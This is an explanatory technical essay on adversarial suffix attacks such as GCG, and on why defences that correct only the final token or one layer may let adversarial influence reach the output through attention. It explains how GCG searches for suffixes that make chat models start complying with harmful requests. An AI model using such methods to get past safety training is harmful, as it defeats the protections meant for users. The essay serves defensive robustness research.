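# Can Defending Only the Final Token or One Layer Stop Adversarial Text Earlier in a Prompt?

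## Adversarial suffixes and defences inside the model

An adversarial suffix is a short run of text that an attacker appends to a language model's input to change the output. Developers can screen the model's input or output for such attacks. Other defences work on the numbers the model computes in between, and some of these read or correct the model's internal state only at the last token of the input, after one chosen layer. The adversarial text mostly sits before that token, and the state at the last token depends on everything before it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the resulting weakness in models that sort text into classes. Whether its findings extend to other models, such as chat models, depends on how those models compute and where they produce their output.

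### From tokens to an output

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence, and T is the last position. The model converts each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every position, called the hidden state, and h(t, l) is the hidden state at position t after layer l.

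In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer adds two updates to what the position already held:

h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

The term m comes from a small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, which processes each position separately. The term a comes from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) bases its analysis of attacked chat models on this fact. In the decoder-only transformers discussed here, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so position 40 can draw on positions 1 to 40 but not on position 41.

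A word at position 5 can therefore affect position T only through attention. But every layer has its own attention step, so the word has many chances to do so, and its influence can travel in stages. For example, position 5 can alter position 30 at one layer, and position 30 can then alter position T a few layers later.

A classifier reads out a result once per input, while a chat model does so for every token of its reply. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made classifiers from ordinary language models by replacing the matrix that scores possible next tokens with a small classification head. The classifiers of He and colleagues are built the same way, with a two-class head that determines the label from the final hidden state at position T. A chat model keeps the scoring matrix. It uses the vector at position T to pick the first token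 of its reply, appends that token to the sequence, then uses the vector at the new last position to pick the next token, and so on. A 300-token reply therefore depends on readings at 300 positions, only the first of which is T.

Chat models also differ from the classifiers of He and colleagues in who controls position T. Chat software wraps the user's text in template tokens, fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some of these come after the suffix, so the attacker does not choose the token at T. In the classifiers, nothing follows the suffix, so the token at T is adversarial.

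Adversarial tokens work better when they are closer to the readout. He et al. placed ten adversarial tokens at different points in film reviews to attack an undefended sentiment classifier built on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The attack succeeded on 97% of inputs when the tokens were at the end of the review and on 58% when they were nine tenths of the way through. It still succeeded on 26% when they were at the very start, which in a typical review is hundreds of positions from the readout.

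### Suffix attacks and how researchers score them

People wrote the first attacks on chat models' safety training by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, using a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG changes only the tokens appended to the user's request. It chooses candidate replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to small changes in the input. These estimates are rough because tokens can't change by small amounts, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the candidates, keeps the single replacement that works best, and repeats the process. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

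When GCG attacks a chat model, it searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. For a classifier, it searches for a suffix that increases the error on the correct label.

Undefended classifiers can be attacked with a simpler search than GCG. He and colleagues also ran a baseline that repeatedly draws ten random tokens and tests them, up to 500 times. Against a film-review classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 93% of inputs, compared with 97% for GCG.

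These percentages are attack success rates. For a classifier, the rate is the share of inputs the model labelled correctly before the attack that it labels wrongly afterwards. Inputs the model already got wrong are left out so that its ordinary errors don't count as attack successes. The rate is valid only if the suffix doesn't change the true label. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample from the tasks whose construction didn't guarantee it.

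A low attack success rate means little unless we know how much computation the attacker used. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computation, against both undefended and adversarially trained models. They ran GCG for up to 128 rounds, while He and colleagues ran it for ten. The latter also attacked only 100 examples per test, so a gap of two or three percentage points between two of their defences could easily be noise.

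Scoring is less clear-cut for chat models, because no correct label exists. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful whenever the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Under that rule, even a nonsensical reply counts as a success. Later work mostly uses another language model to judge whether the reply answers the harmful request. Howe and colleagues did so, and counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack. Such judges can be wrong: in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the attacks their judge marked as successful may have been false positives. Attack success rates on chat models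 are therefore not directly comparable with those on classifiers.

All these attacks share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attacker chooses tokens but cannot edit the hidden states directly, so any damage there has to come from text. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows the model's weights, which GCG needs to compute gradients. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on open models often worked on the commercial chatbots of 2023 as well.

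He and colleagues gave their attacker the weights and let GCG compute gradients through the defence, so the search ran against the defended model. This is a fair test, but they did not try an attacker who deliberately exploits knowledge of which positions or layer the defence covers, or attacks that reword the whole input.

### Training against attacks on hidden states

Adversarial training is the usual defence against such attacks. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond correctly anyway. This is slow for text because every training example needs its own search through discrete tokens.

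Latent adversarial training moves the attack to the hidden states, where the numbers vary continuously and a gradient can be followed directly. An early version comes from image recognition. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that classifiers trained to withstand altered images remained easy to fool at their inner layers, and proposed training against perturbations there. For language models, He and colleagues write the objective like this:

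minimise over θ the average of: ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ℓ(f(x; H̃), y)

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, f the model's output and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The first term trains the model to perform well on ordinary inputs. The second trains it to perform well even under the worst alteration of the hidden states at one layer. H̃ is the altered copy of those states, the maximum runs over all alterations up to a fixed size ε, and λ sets the weight of the second term. To find a bad alteration, the trainer takes a step that raises the loss, brings the alteration back within ε if it is too large, and repeats. He and colleagues estimate that eight such steps per training example account for about two thirds of the total computation.

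In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb hidden states during training to prepare the model for attacks that nobody has found yet. They say explicitly that they are not defending against an attacker with access to the hidden states. Not every hidden state can arise from real text, so the training covers some states that no attacker could produce. The hope is that it also covers the states that real attacks could produce.

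Latent adversarial training does not always protect against real suffixes. On the Llama film-review classifier, applying it to the full model cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 2%. On PasswordMatch, where a Pythia-1.4B classifier decides whether two strings in the prompt are equal, it cut the rate only from 92% to 88%. Inputs in that task are 12–20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix is long relative to the prompt. A rival method that trains on actual GCG text cut the rate to 4%. The perturbed hidden states used in latent adversarial training evidently do not always resemble those a real suffix produces.

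The method can be applied to many positions at once. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to chat models by perturbing the hidden states at the prompt's positions, at four layers spread through the network. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, although their recipe also included refusal training and perturbations of the input vectors, and refusal training alone had already reduced the rate to 3.9%. Their version updates the model's weights, which process every position. The restriction to a single position arises when a developer wants to leave those weights unchanged.

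### A correction at one position

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, freezes all the weights of the model and trains a small correction to its hidden states. *ReFT* (2024) introduced the method as a cheap way to adapt a model to new tasks, with no thought of defence. Its main variant replaces a hidden state h with

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The hidden state h is a vector of d numbers. R is a matrix with r rows and d columns whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one, and Rh measures how far h extends along each of them. W is another matrix of the same shape, b is a list of r numbers, and Wh + b gives the target values for h along those directions, as learned in training. The bracket is the difference between the target values and the current ones. Rᵀ, which is R with its rows and columns exchanged, turns that difference back into a vector of d numbers, which the formula adds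 to h. This overwrites h along the r directions and leaves it unchanged along every direction perpendicular to them.

The number r is the rank. Consider a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (5, 2, −1), and a correction of rank 1 whose direction is the first coordinate. Suppose training has produced W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0, so that the desired first value is a copy of the second. The corrected state is (2, 2, −1). If an attacker changes the first number from 5 to 9, the correction still returns (2, 2, −1), which removes the attacker's change. If the attacker instead changes the third number from −1 to 4, the correction returns (2, 2, 4), and the change remains. A real hidden state has thousands of directions, and a correction of rank r can repair only r of them.

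Low ranks are often enough for everyday adaptation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats rank 4 as a competitive baseline for steering a model's behaviour. Defence seems to need a much higher rank. With rank 4 on the Llama film-review classifier, He and colleagues saw GCG succeed on 94% of inputs, hardly better than no defence. Its success rate fell to 87% at rank 16, 56% at rank 32 and 15% at rank 64. These results cover one model and one dataset, but the drop is far too large to be chance, even with a sample of only 100.

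Even at rank 64, the correction amounts to only 0.0066% of the model's parameters, or roughly half a million out of eight billion. He and colleagues combine the correction with latent adversarial training. In the Llama runs, they perturb hidden states at layer 4 and train a correction at layer 8 to undo the harm, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

The formula does not specify where to apply the correction. *ReFT* defines an intervention as a function, a set of positions and a layer. A defence of the last token alone is the case in which the set contains only the final position, T. This option appeals to designers because the output comes from T, so a repair there seems to fix whatever matters. Research on jailbreaks has encouraged the same habit. Ben-Tov and colleagues observe that most studies of how these attacks work inside a model compare hidden states at the last position before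 the reply, and then steer the model with low-rank edits. They add that this focus had lacked a systematic justification.

The other reason to correct only one position is that it uses fewer parameters, but this holds only when each position has its own R, W and b. *ReFT* also describes a tied version, in which several positions share a single correction. Correcting twenty positions then takes no more parameters than correcting one, and only a little more computation. *ReFT* treats the number of corrected positions, at the start and at the end of the prompt, as a setting to tune.

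The case for correcting only T therefore rests mainly on the idea that the last position decides the output. To test that idea, suppose a defence restores h(T, l), the hidden state at position T and layer l, to exactly the value it would have had without the attack, while the earlier positions keep whatever the adversarial text put there. Is the output then safe? A classifier's output counts as safe if the label is the one it gave before the attack, and a chat model's if the model still refuses what it refused before. If the correction comes after a classifier's last layer, the output is always safe, because the head reads only that vector. The question remains open below the last layer, where more rounds of attention come between the corrected vector and the output, and for chat models, which still have the rest of the reply to write.

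## How attention carries earlier text to the final token

Suppose a defence exactly restores position T at layer 8 of a 32-layer classifier. At layer 9, attention again carries information to T from the positions that the defence did not change. The adversarial text can alter what T receives by changing what those positions contain and how heavily attention weights each of them.

### What one attention head computes

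Each attention step consists of several heads, which run in parallel and have separate weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads act independently and each adds its result to the hidden state. Following a single head is therefore enough to see how attention carries earlier text to the final token.

The head computes a query from the hidden state at T. It also computes a key and a value from the hidden state at every position t, including T itself:

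q_T = W_Q h_T

k_t = W_K h_t

v_t = W_V h_t

The hidden states h come from the layer below, and the three matrices are fixed weights that the head learned in training. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score for that position, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

s_t = q_T · k_t / √d

α_{T,t} = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The factor √d only keeps the scores in a convenient range. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head's output at T is the average of the values under those weights:

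o_T = Σ_t α_{T,t} v_t

A final matrix converts this output to the size of the hidden state. The query and the keys determine where the head reads from, and the values determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

### The value path and the attention-weight path

Now let an attack change the hidden state at some earlier position from h_t to h_t + Δ_t. The key at that position changes by W_K Δ_t and the value by W_V Δ_t, so a single change in the hidden state usually affects both. A hat marks a quantity under attack. The change in the head's output is

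ô_T − o_T = Σ α̂_{T,t} v̂_t − Σ α_{T,t} v_t

Adding and subtracting Σ α_{T,t} v̂_t and regrouping the terms gives

ô_T − o_T = Σ α_{T,t} (v̂_t − v_t) + Σ (α̂_{T,t} − α_{T,t}) v̂_t

This split, which He and colleagues use in their proofs, is exact. The sum on the left is the value path, in which the attacked positions hold different content but T attends to them with the same weights as before. The other sum is the attention-weight path, which covers all effects of changes in the weights.

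In a small example with four positions, each value is a single number instead of a vector, and position 4 is the final position, T. The attack has altered positions 2 and 3, and the defence has restored position 4 exactly.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean value | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
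| Attacked score | 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Attacked weight | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Attacked value | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the attack, the output is 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4. If the attack changes only the values, the output becomes −0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0. If the attacked keys also raise the scores at positions 2 and 3 to 1.25, the weights change as shown and the output becomes −0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.5. The total change is 0.9, with 0.4 from the value path and 0.5 from the attention-weight path. The attack reversed the sign of the head's output at position T, even though it had not changed position T before this layer.

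Position 1 lost half its weight even though its key and value stayed the same. The weights must add up to 1, so any weight one position gains comes from the others. In a chat model, position 1 might be the harmful request that should trigger a refusal, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the request contributes less to the final position when a successful suffix follows it.

Restoring T does keep the query clean at this layer, because the query comes from T's own hidden state. The attack can dilute the attention on the untouched positions, but it can't reorder them here, and the ratio between positions 1 and 4 stays at two to one. This protection lasts only one layer, because the next query comes from a hidden state that now includes the 0.5.

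The split into 0.4 and 0.5 depends partly on a convention. If the attack had changed only the keys, the output would have moved from −0.4 to −0.2, a change of 0.2. The remaining 0.3 of the 0.5 arises only when the keys and values both change, because the extra attention then lands on altered content. The formula above counts that 0.3 under the attention-weight path. An equally valid formula, with the new weights in the value term and the old values in the weight term, counts it under the value path, which gives 0.7 for the value path and 0.2 for the attention-weight path. Both formulas give a total of 0.9.

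The two paths can also offset each other. Suppose the attacked values are still 1, but the attacked keys attract less attention than before, and the weights become (0.56, 0.08, 0.08, 0.28). The output is then −0.56 + 0.16 = −0.4, the same as the clean result. An attacker has no reason to search for such a case, but it shows that uncorrected positions don't always produce a change at T. The lower bound on leakage that He and colleagues prove has to allow for this.

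To isolate the value path in a real model, one can run the model twice, recording all the attention weights on the first run and imposing them on the second, as Elhage and colleagues describe. If the first run uses the clean prompt and the second uses the attacked one, any remaining change at T must have come through the values.

Freezing the attention weights, though, hides why a head reads from one token and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report that this hidden step was central to the computation for many of the prompts they had studied with frozen weights. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then a second sentence that breaks off after "Aunt", and continues with "Sally". They then removed the part of the hidden state at "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt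 or uncle, but only where selected heads compute their attention scores. They left the values those heads read unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names.

Changing the keys alone can therefore change a model's output. The experiment edited hidden states directly on an ordinary prompt, so it doesn't show how often adversarial text works this way. But it rules out a defence that checks only the content T receives and ignores what determines where T attends.

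### Ordinary text after the attack changes too

Every position reads from earlier text, not only T, so an attack spreads beyond its own tokens.

Let s be the position of the first adversarial token. Positions before s can't attend to it, so their hidden states stay the same at every layer. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the first layer mixes some of the altered content into every position from s + 1 to T. Barring an exact cancellation, the hidden states at all these positions differ from their clean versions, even at positions that hold the user's own unaltered words. This argument doesn't establish a minimum size for the change, which may be tiny at many positions.

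If a ten-token attack comes at the end of a 300-token film review, ten positions differ from a clean run. If it comes nine tenths of the way through the review, 40 positions differ, because the 30 review tokens after the attack are also affected. If it comes at the start, all 310 positions differ.

He and colleagues assume in their theorems that only the attacked suffix has altered hidden states. This holds in their main setting, where the suffix comes last, but not when the text is inserted earlier, or in chat models, where the suffix also alters the template tokens' hidden states. Correcting only the adversarial tokens at a middle layer would leave the template tokens altered, and T would still attend to them.

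The adversarial tokens contain the whole attack only before the first layer, because attention in each layer can carry their information to later tokens. A filter that finds and deletes the adversarial tokens from the text therefore doesn't need to do anything else, while a defence inside the model also has to deal with the tokens that follow them.

### Influence that arrives before and after the correction

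By layer l, some of the adversarial text's influence has reached T and is mixed into h(T, l). A good enough correction to that vector removes this part. More influence reaches T at layers l + 1 and above, when T attends to positions that the defence left uncorrected. A correction at layer l, however accurate, cannot remove this later influence.

The same token can contribute to both. Attention copies information without removing it from the source, and Elhage and colleagues note that information added to a hidden state persists unless a later layer deletes it. So T can attend to an adversarial token at layer 3 and again at layer 9.

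Adversarial tokens can also influence the final token indirectly in late layers, through tokens that attended to them earlier. With two layers, information has three routes from position 2 to position 4. It can move to position 4 in the first layer and stay there, stay at position 2 and move in the second layer, or move to position 3 in the first layer and position 4 in the second. Real models have many attention heads in every layer, and Kamath and colleagues note that the number of possible paths through these heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points.

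The intermediate steps can also change where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one: by altering its values, its keys or its query. Through the values, adversarial content travels in stages. Through the keys, an adversarial token can make T attend more to an ordinary word at position 30 that was never part of the attack. Through the query, it can change which kinds of tokens T attends to. A correction at T resets the query for the next layer, as in the four-position example, but the query at the layer after that already depends on any adversarial information that reached T in between.

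How much earlier text influences the final token in late layers varies with the task. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three open models of six to seven billion parameters for the capitals of countries. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden states for a country's name, such as "Italy", with those for "France" from another prompt, and left every other position unchanged, including the last. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in roughly the lower two thirds of their layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third.

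Defending T alone creates a similar situation. When the swap was made, the final position was exactly as it would have been for Italy, and only an earlier position was wrong. If the swap came below the transition point, later layers used the wrong country's information and the answer changed to match. Above that point, T already held the information it needed, so changing the earlier position had no effect on the answer.

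The top-third boundary does not hold for every task. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the hidden states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length. For capitals, the models did as well as normal when the replacement came in about the top 30% of layers. A model trained for mathematics, tested on sums with single-digit numbers, did as well as normal only when the replacement came in the top 10%, and removing attention from the upper layers altogether reduced its accuracy to chance. On a reading-comprehension task, two of the three models did worse than normal however late the replacement came.

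None of these prompts was an attack, and the models date from 2023. An attacker searching for tokens that defeat a defended model may find ones whose influence arrives unusually late, because the correction misses those. Timing also depends on where the adversarial text is. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that, in successful attacks on a Llama chat model, adversarial tokens at the start of the prompt received more attention in the earlier layers and less in the later ones.

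### Two complete ways to block the route

Everything a model computes above layer l depends on the prompt only through the hidden states at layer l. If a defence restores every perturbed position at that layer, from the first adversarial token to T, all the hidden states there match those of a clean run. Every later layer and the output then match too, however badly the attack disturbed the layers below. The defence therefore needs to act at only one layer, but it has to restore every position that changed, including those in the ordinary text after the attack.

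A defence can instead protect only T by controlling everything it receives at every layer. The MLP at T uses only what is already there, so if T's input vector and every attention update to T have their clean values, every hidden state at T is clean too, regardless of what happens at other positions. In a chat model, T's input vector is already clean because it comes from a template token, but in a classifier under a suffix attack, the defence has to fix that vector as well.

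"Everything" includes the attention weights. In the four-position example, if a defence restores the values at positions 2 and 3 but leaves the attacked keys in place, no adversarial content reaches the output. The output is still −0.2 instead of −0.4, because position 1 has only half its proper weight.

Blocking all attention to the attacked positions closes both paths, but it doesn't reproduce the clean result either. The remaining weights increase to two thirds for position 1 and one third for position 4 so that they still sum to 1, and the output becomes about −0.67, as if positions 2 and 3 didn't exist. That is the right target when the attacked positions are a suffix that an attacker added to a finished prompt, but it discards legitimate information when they would otherwise hold part of the user's text.

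Ben-Tov and colleagues use this kind of blocking, known as attention knockout, to study attacked chat models. At every layer, they set the attention scores from all the template tokens after the suffix to the suffix itself to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. If they had cut only the direct connection to T, information from the suffix could still have reached it through the other template tokens. The experiment also requires knowing which tokens are adversarial, information that a deployed defence doesn't have.

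Blocking only some heads can be unreliable because other heads may compensate. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the answer, and they suspect that heads in later layers were compensating for the altered ones. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many alterations to get the same effect. They leave closer study to future work, but if heads also compensate during attacks, a defence that finds and blocks the few heads a suffix currently uses may only shift the attack to other heads.

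A defence that combines the two approaches can also be complete. For example, it could restore T at layer 8 and control what T receives from layer 9 onwards. It wouldn't need to control the first eight layers, because restoring T at layer 8 removes whatever T received in them, but it must control every later layer.

If the attacker has added tokens, the original prompt has no hidden states to restore at those positions. One can instead compare the attacked prompt with one of the same length that has harmless filler in those places. He and colleagues avoid the problem in training by perturbing the hidden states of unattacked inputs, so every position has a clean version.

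A prompt of 310 tokens in a 32-layer model produces 9,920 hidden states, not counting the input vectors. If the adversarial text is at the start, restoring one layer means correcting 310 of them. Controlling what T receives means handling 32 attention updates, each of which draws on up to 310 positions. Defending T at one layer corrects only one hidden state. Below the top layer, T's later attention updates can still draw on the other, uncorrected positions, so this defence neither restores the layer nor controls what T receives.

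## What has been proved about defending only the last token

In the four-position example, restoring T still left a change of 0.9 in what T received at the next layer, though the change was zero when the two paths cancelled. He et al. prove a lower bound on this change in a theorem titled "Last-token defense is insufficient". The bound is correct, but they did not measure the quantities that determine whether it guarantees any leakage in a real model.

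### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns one attention head in the layer directly after the correction. The attack has changed the hidden states at the last k positions, including T. The defence brings T back to within a distance ε_T of its clean state. It leaves the other k − 1 positions as they were, each displaced from its clean state by a vector Δ_t. If a hat now marks the run with both the attack and the defence, the theorem is

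‖ô_T − o_T‖ ≥ ‖Σ α_{T,t} W_V Δ_t‖ − E_attn − E_T

The sum runs over the k − 1 uncorrected positions, from T − k + 1 to T − 1. Double bars around a vector mean its length, so the left side is the distance between the head's output at T and its clean output. Double bars around a matrix mean the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

On the right, the weights α_{T,t} are those of the clean run, so the sum is the leakage through the value path from the uncorrected positions. The theorem then subtracts two allowances:

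E_attn = Σ |α̂_{T,t} − α_{T,t}| ‖v̂_t‖

E_T = α_{T,T} ‖W_V‖ ε_T

E_attn, summed over positions 1 to T, is the most that the changed attention weights could contribute. E_T is the most that an imperfect repair of T could contribute through T's own value, and it is zero when the repair is exact.

The proof starts from the exact split into a value path and an attention-weight path. The value path has a part from the uncorrected positions and a part from T itself, so the change in the output is a sum of three vectors:

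ô_T − o_T = Σ α_{T,t} W_V Δ_t + α_{T,T} (v̂_T − v_T) + Σ (α̂_{T,t} − α_{T,t}) v̂_t

By the reverse triangle inequality, the sum of the three vectors is at least as long as the leakage from the uncorrected positions minus the lengths of the other two vectors. Similarly, someone who walks ten miles north and then three miles in any direction ends up at least seven miles from the start. The part from T is no longer than E_T, because W_V stretches the remaining error ε_T by at most a factor of ‖W_V‖. The attention-weight part is no longer than E_attn, which adds up the lengths of its pieces as if they all pointed the same way.

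He and colleagues state the theorem under an assumption about how smoothly attention responds to its inputs, but this inequality holds without that assumption and for perturbations of any size. The assumption matters only later, when they estimate E_attn.

### The bound on the four-position example

In the example, the defence restored T exactly, so E_T is zero, and the value path contributed 0.4. The attack changed the weights at positions 1, 2 and 3 by 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. The attacked values there all have length 1, so E_attn is 0.5. Position 4 adds nothing because its value is zero. The true change is 0.9, but the bound is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which gives no information because a length is never negative.

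If the attacked keys raise the scores at positions 2 and 3 by only about 0.12 instead of 1.25, the weights become (0.38, 0.215, 0.215, 0.19), E_attn falls to 0.05, and the bound rises to 0.35, compared with a true change of 0.45. The table also includes the case in which the two paths cancelled.

| Attacked weights | True change | Value path | E_attn | Theorem 1 | Same proof, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
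| (0.2, 0.35, 0.35, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.38, 0.215, 0.215, 0.19) | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| (0.56, 0.08, 0.08, 0.28) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The bound fails on the strongest attack because it always subtracts the effect of the attention-weight path, even when that path adds to the damage. It subtracts this effect because it must also hold for the case in the bottom row, where the changed weights completely cancel the changed values. The bound is exact in that case, so improving it requires more information about the direction in which the weights move the output.

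This weakness matters for real suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful GCG suffixes take an unusually large share of the attention, and that the suffixes that work on the most requests take the largest share. Such attacks make E_attn large, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest where the attention-weight path does the most harm.

Some of the looseness is avoidable. Applying the same proof to the other version of the split gives the bounds in the last column. For the strongest attack, that bound is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is a useful guarantee. The example favors this version because most of the clean values are zero, but both bounds are always valid, so one can use the larger.

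E_attn also grows with any component that all the values share. If we add 10 to every clean and attacked value in the example, the true change is still 0.9, because the weights sum to 1 in both runs. But the bound for the strongest attack drops from −0.1 to −5.7.

### The Lipschitz assumption

To compute E_attn, one needs the attacked weights, which are known only after running the attack. He and colleagues replace it with an estimate based on the size of the perturbations. For this they assume that, near the clean run, attention weights are locally Lipschitz in the query and keys:

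Σ |α̂_{T,t} − α_{T,t}| ≤ L_α (‖q̂_T − q_T‖ + Σ ‖k̂_t − k_t‖)

This means the total change in the attention weights is at most a fixed multiple, L_α, of the total change in the query and keys. He and colleagues call this standard and cite *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020), whose main theorem is that ordinary attention is *not* Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, a token whose query is zero attends equally to every position, so the head outputs a plain average. If the other tokens' vectors are very far apart, a tiny change in the query shifts attention towards some of them and changes the output a lot. No fixed multiple of the input change bounds the output change in every such case.

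Kim and colleagues add that attention is Lipschitz when its inputs are bounded, with a constant that depends on the bound. Real transformers meet this condition because, as Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, normalisation layers rescale each token's vector before the attention step, which keeps the vectors within a range set by the model's weights. The assumption is therefore safe, but the size of L_α remains an open question. L_α limits how much the changed weights could cancel the leakage, so a large value weakens the guarantee. In arguments that a model is robust, by contrast, a Lipschitz constant usually limits the damage.

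If the defence restores T exactly, the query is clean and a usable constant L_α is easy to derive. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the attention weights change by at most half as much as the scores, in any of the usual norms. Each score is q_T · k_t / √d, so L_α can be ‖q_T‖ / (2√d), however much the keys change.

### When leakage is guaranteed

Corollary 1 puts the estimate into the theorem. It needs two more conditions: no value in the defended run is longer than M_V, and all the uncorrected perturbations point in the same direction. That is, Δ_t = δ_t u, where u has length one and the sizes δ_t are not negative. He and colleagues define

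γ = ‖W_V u‖ · min α_{T,t}

κ = M_V L_α ‖W_K‖

The minimum is over the uncorrected suffix positions. γ is the least leakage that a unit of perturbation causes through the value path, and κ is the most that the same unit could take away through the attention weights. When the defence restores T exactly, the corollary is

‖ô_T − o_T‖ ≥ (γ − κ) Σ δ_t

An imperfect repair subtracts a further amount proportional to ε_T. If γ exceeds κ, leakage is certain, and its guaranteed minimum grows in proportion to the total perturbation.

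In the four-position example, we can treat the attack as a perturbation of size 1 at each of positions 2 and 3. Each unit changes a value by 1, so γ is 0.2, the clean weight on each position. With the milder attack, each unit raises a score by 0.12 and M_V is 1, so κ is half of 0.12, or 0.06. The guaranteed change is (0.2 − 0.06) × 2 = 0.28, less than the 0.35 from the theorem itself. With the stronger attack, κ is 0.625, which is larger than γ, so there is no guarantee.

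The condition that perturbations at different positions share a direction prevents them from cancelling each other. A GCG suffix consists of different tokens chosen one at a time, and He and colleagues present no evidence that these tokens push the hidden states in a common direction.

Long suffixes make γ small. The k − 1 uncorrected positions share a total weight of at most 1, so the smallest of their weights is at most 1/(k − 1), and

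γ ≤ ‖W_V u‖ / (k − 1)

The limit is ‖W_V u‖/9 for a ten-token suffix and ‖W_V u‖/19 for a twenty-token suffix. With κ fixed, the condition γ > κ becomes harder to meet as the suffix grows, although a longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to choose.

The true γ is usually well below this limit, because the suffix doesn't receive all the attention. In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token of the input, which is typically a marker with no content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention went there for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. A head with that pattern leaves at most about 20% for nine uncorrected positions, which lowers the limit from 0.11 to about 0.022 times ‖W_V u‖. This is only a rough guide, because heads differ and the models He and colleagues tested are far smaller. A suffix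 that attracts attention can't raise γ, because γ uses the attention weights from the clean run.

Concentrated attention also lowers κ, but by less than it lowers the limit on γ. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention becomes less sensitive to its inputs when one position takes nearly all the weight. For small changes, the factor of one half in L_α can be replaced by 2p(1 − p), where p is the largest weight. At p = 0.8, this factor is 0.32, a reduction of about a third, while the limit on γ falls by four fifths.

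Part of the penalty for long suffixes comes from the proof, not from attention itself. If a position has weight p, raising its score by a small amount x changes all the weights by a total of 2p(1 − p)x. A position with little weight therefore has little effect through either path. But the corollary applies the most sensitive position's constant, L_α, to every position. Using a separate constant for each position would remove much of the penalty, at least for small perturbations.

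The linear growth also has a limit. Larger perturbations at uncorrected positions eventually produce longer values, so M_V must increase, and κ increases with it, until κ exceeds γ. Normalisation, which He and colleagues leave out of their equations, separately limits the growth by keeping every value below a fixed length. The head's output is an average of values, so no perturbation can move it arbitrarily far.

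He and colleagues report no measured value of γ, κ, L_α or M_V for any head in their classifiers, so it is unknown whether the condition holds in the models they attacked. Someone with the weights could estimate all four, but would have to choose the inputs carefully, because measurements on ordinary text could underestimate κ. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues found that the sensitivity of attention grew roughly with the fourth root of the input's length on ordinary text, but grew with the square root on inputs they constructed to make it sensitive.

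### Small perturbations almost always leak

One doesn't need γ > κ to show that last-token defence is leaky. Kim and colleagues worked out the derivative of attention, which gives the effect of a small perturbation without any worst-case allowance. If the attack shifts a single earlier position t by a small Δ and the defence restores T exactly, the head's output at T changes by approximately

α_{T,t} [ W_V Δ + (q_T · W_K Δ / √d)(v_t − o_T) ]

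The term W_V Δ is the changed content, and the other term is the shift in attention. When position t gains weight, the output moves towards the value at t and away from the previous average.

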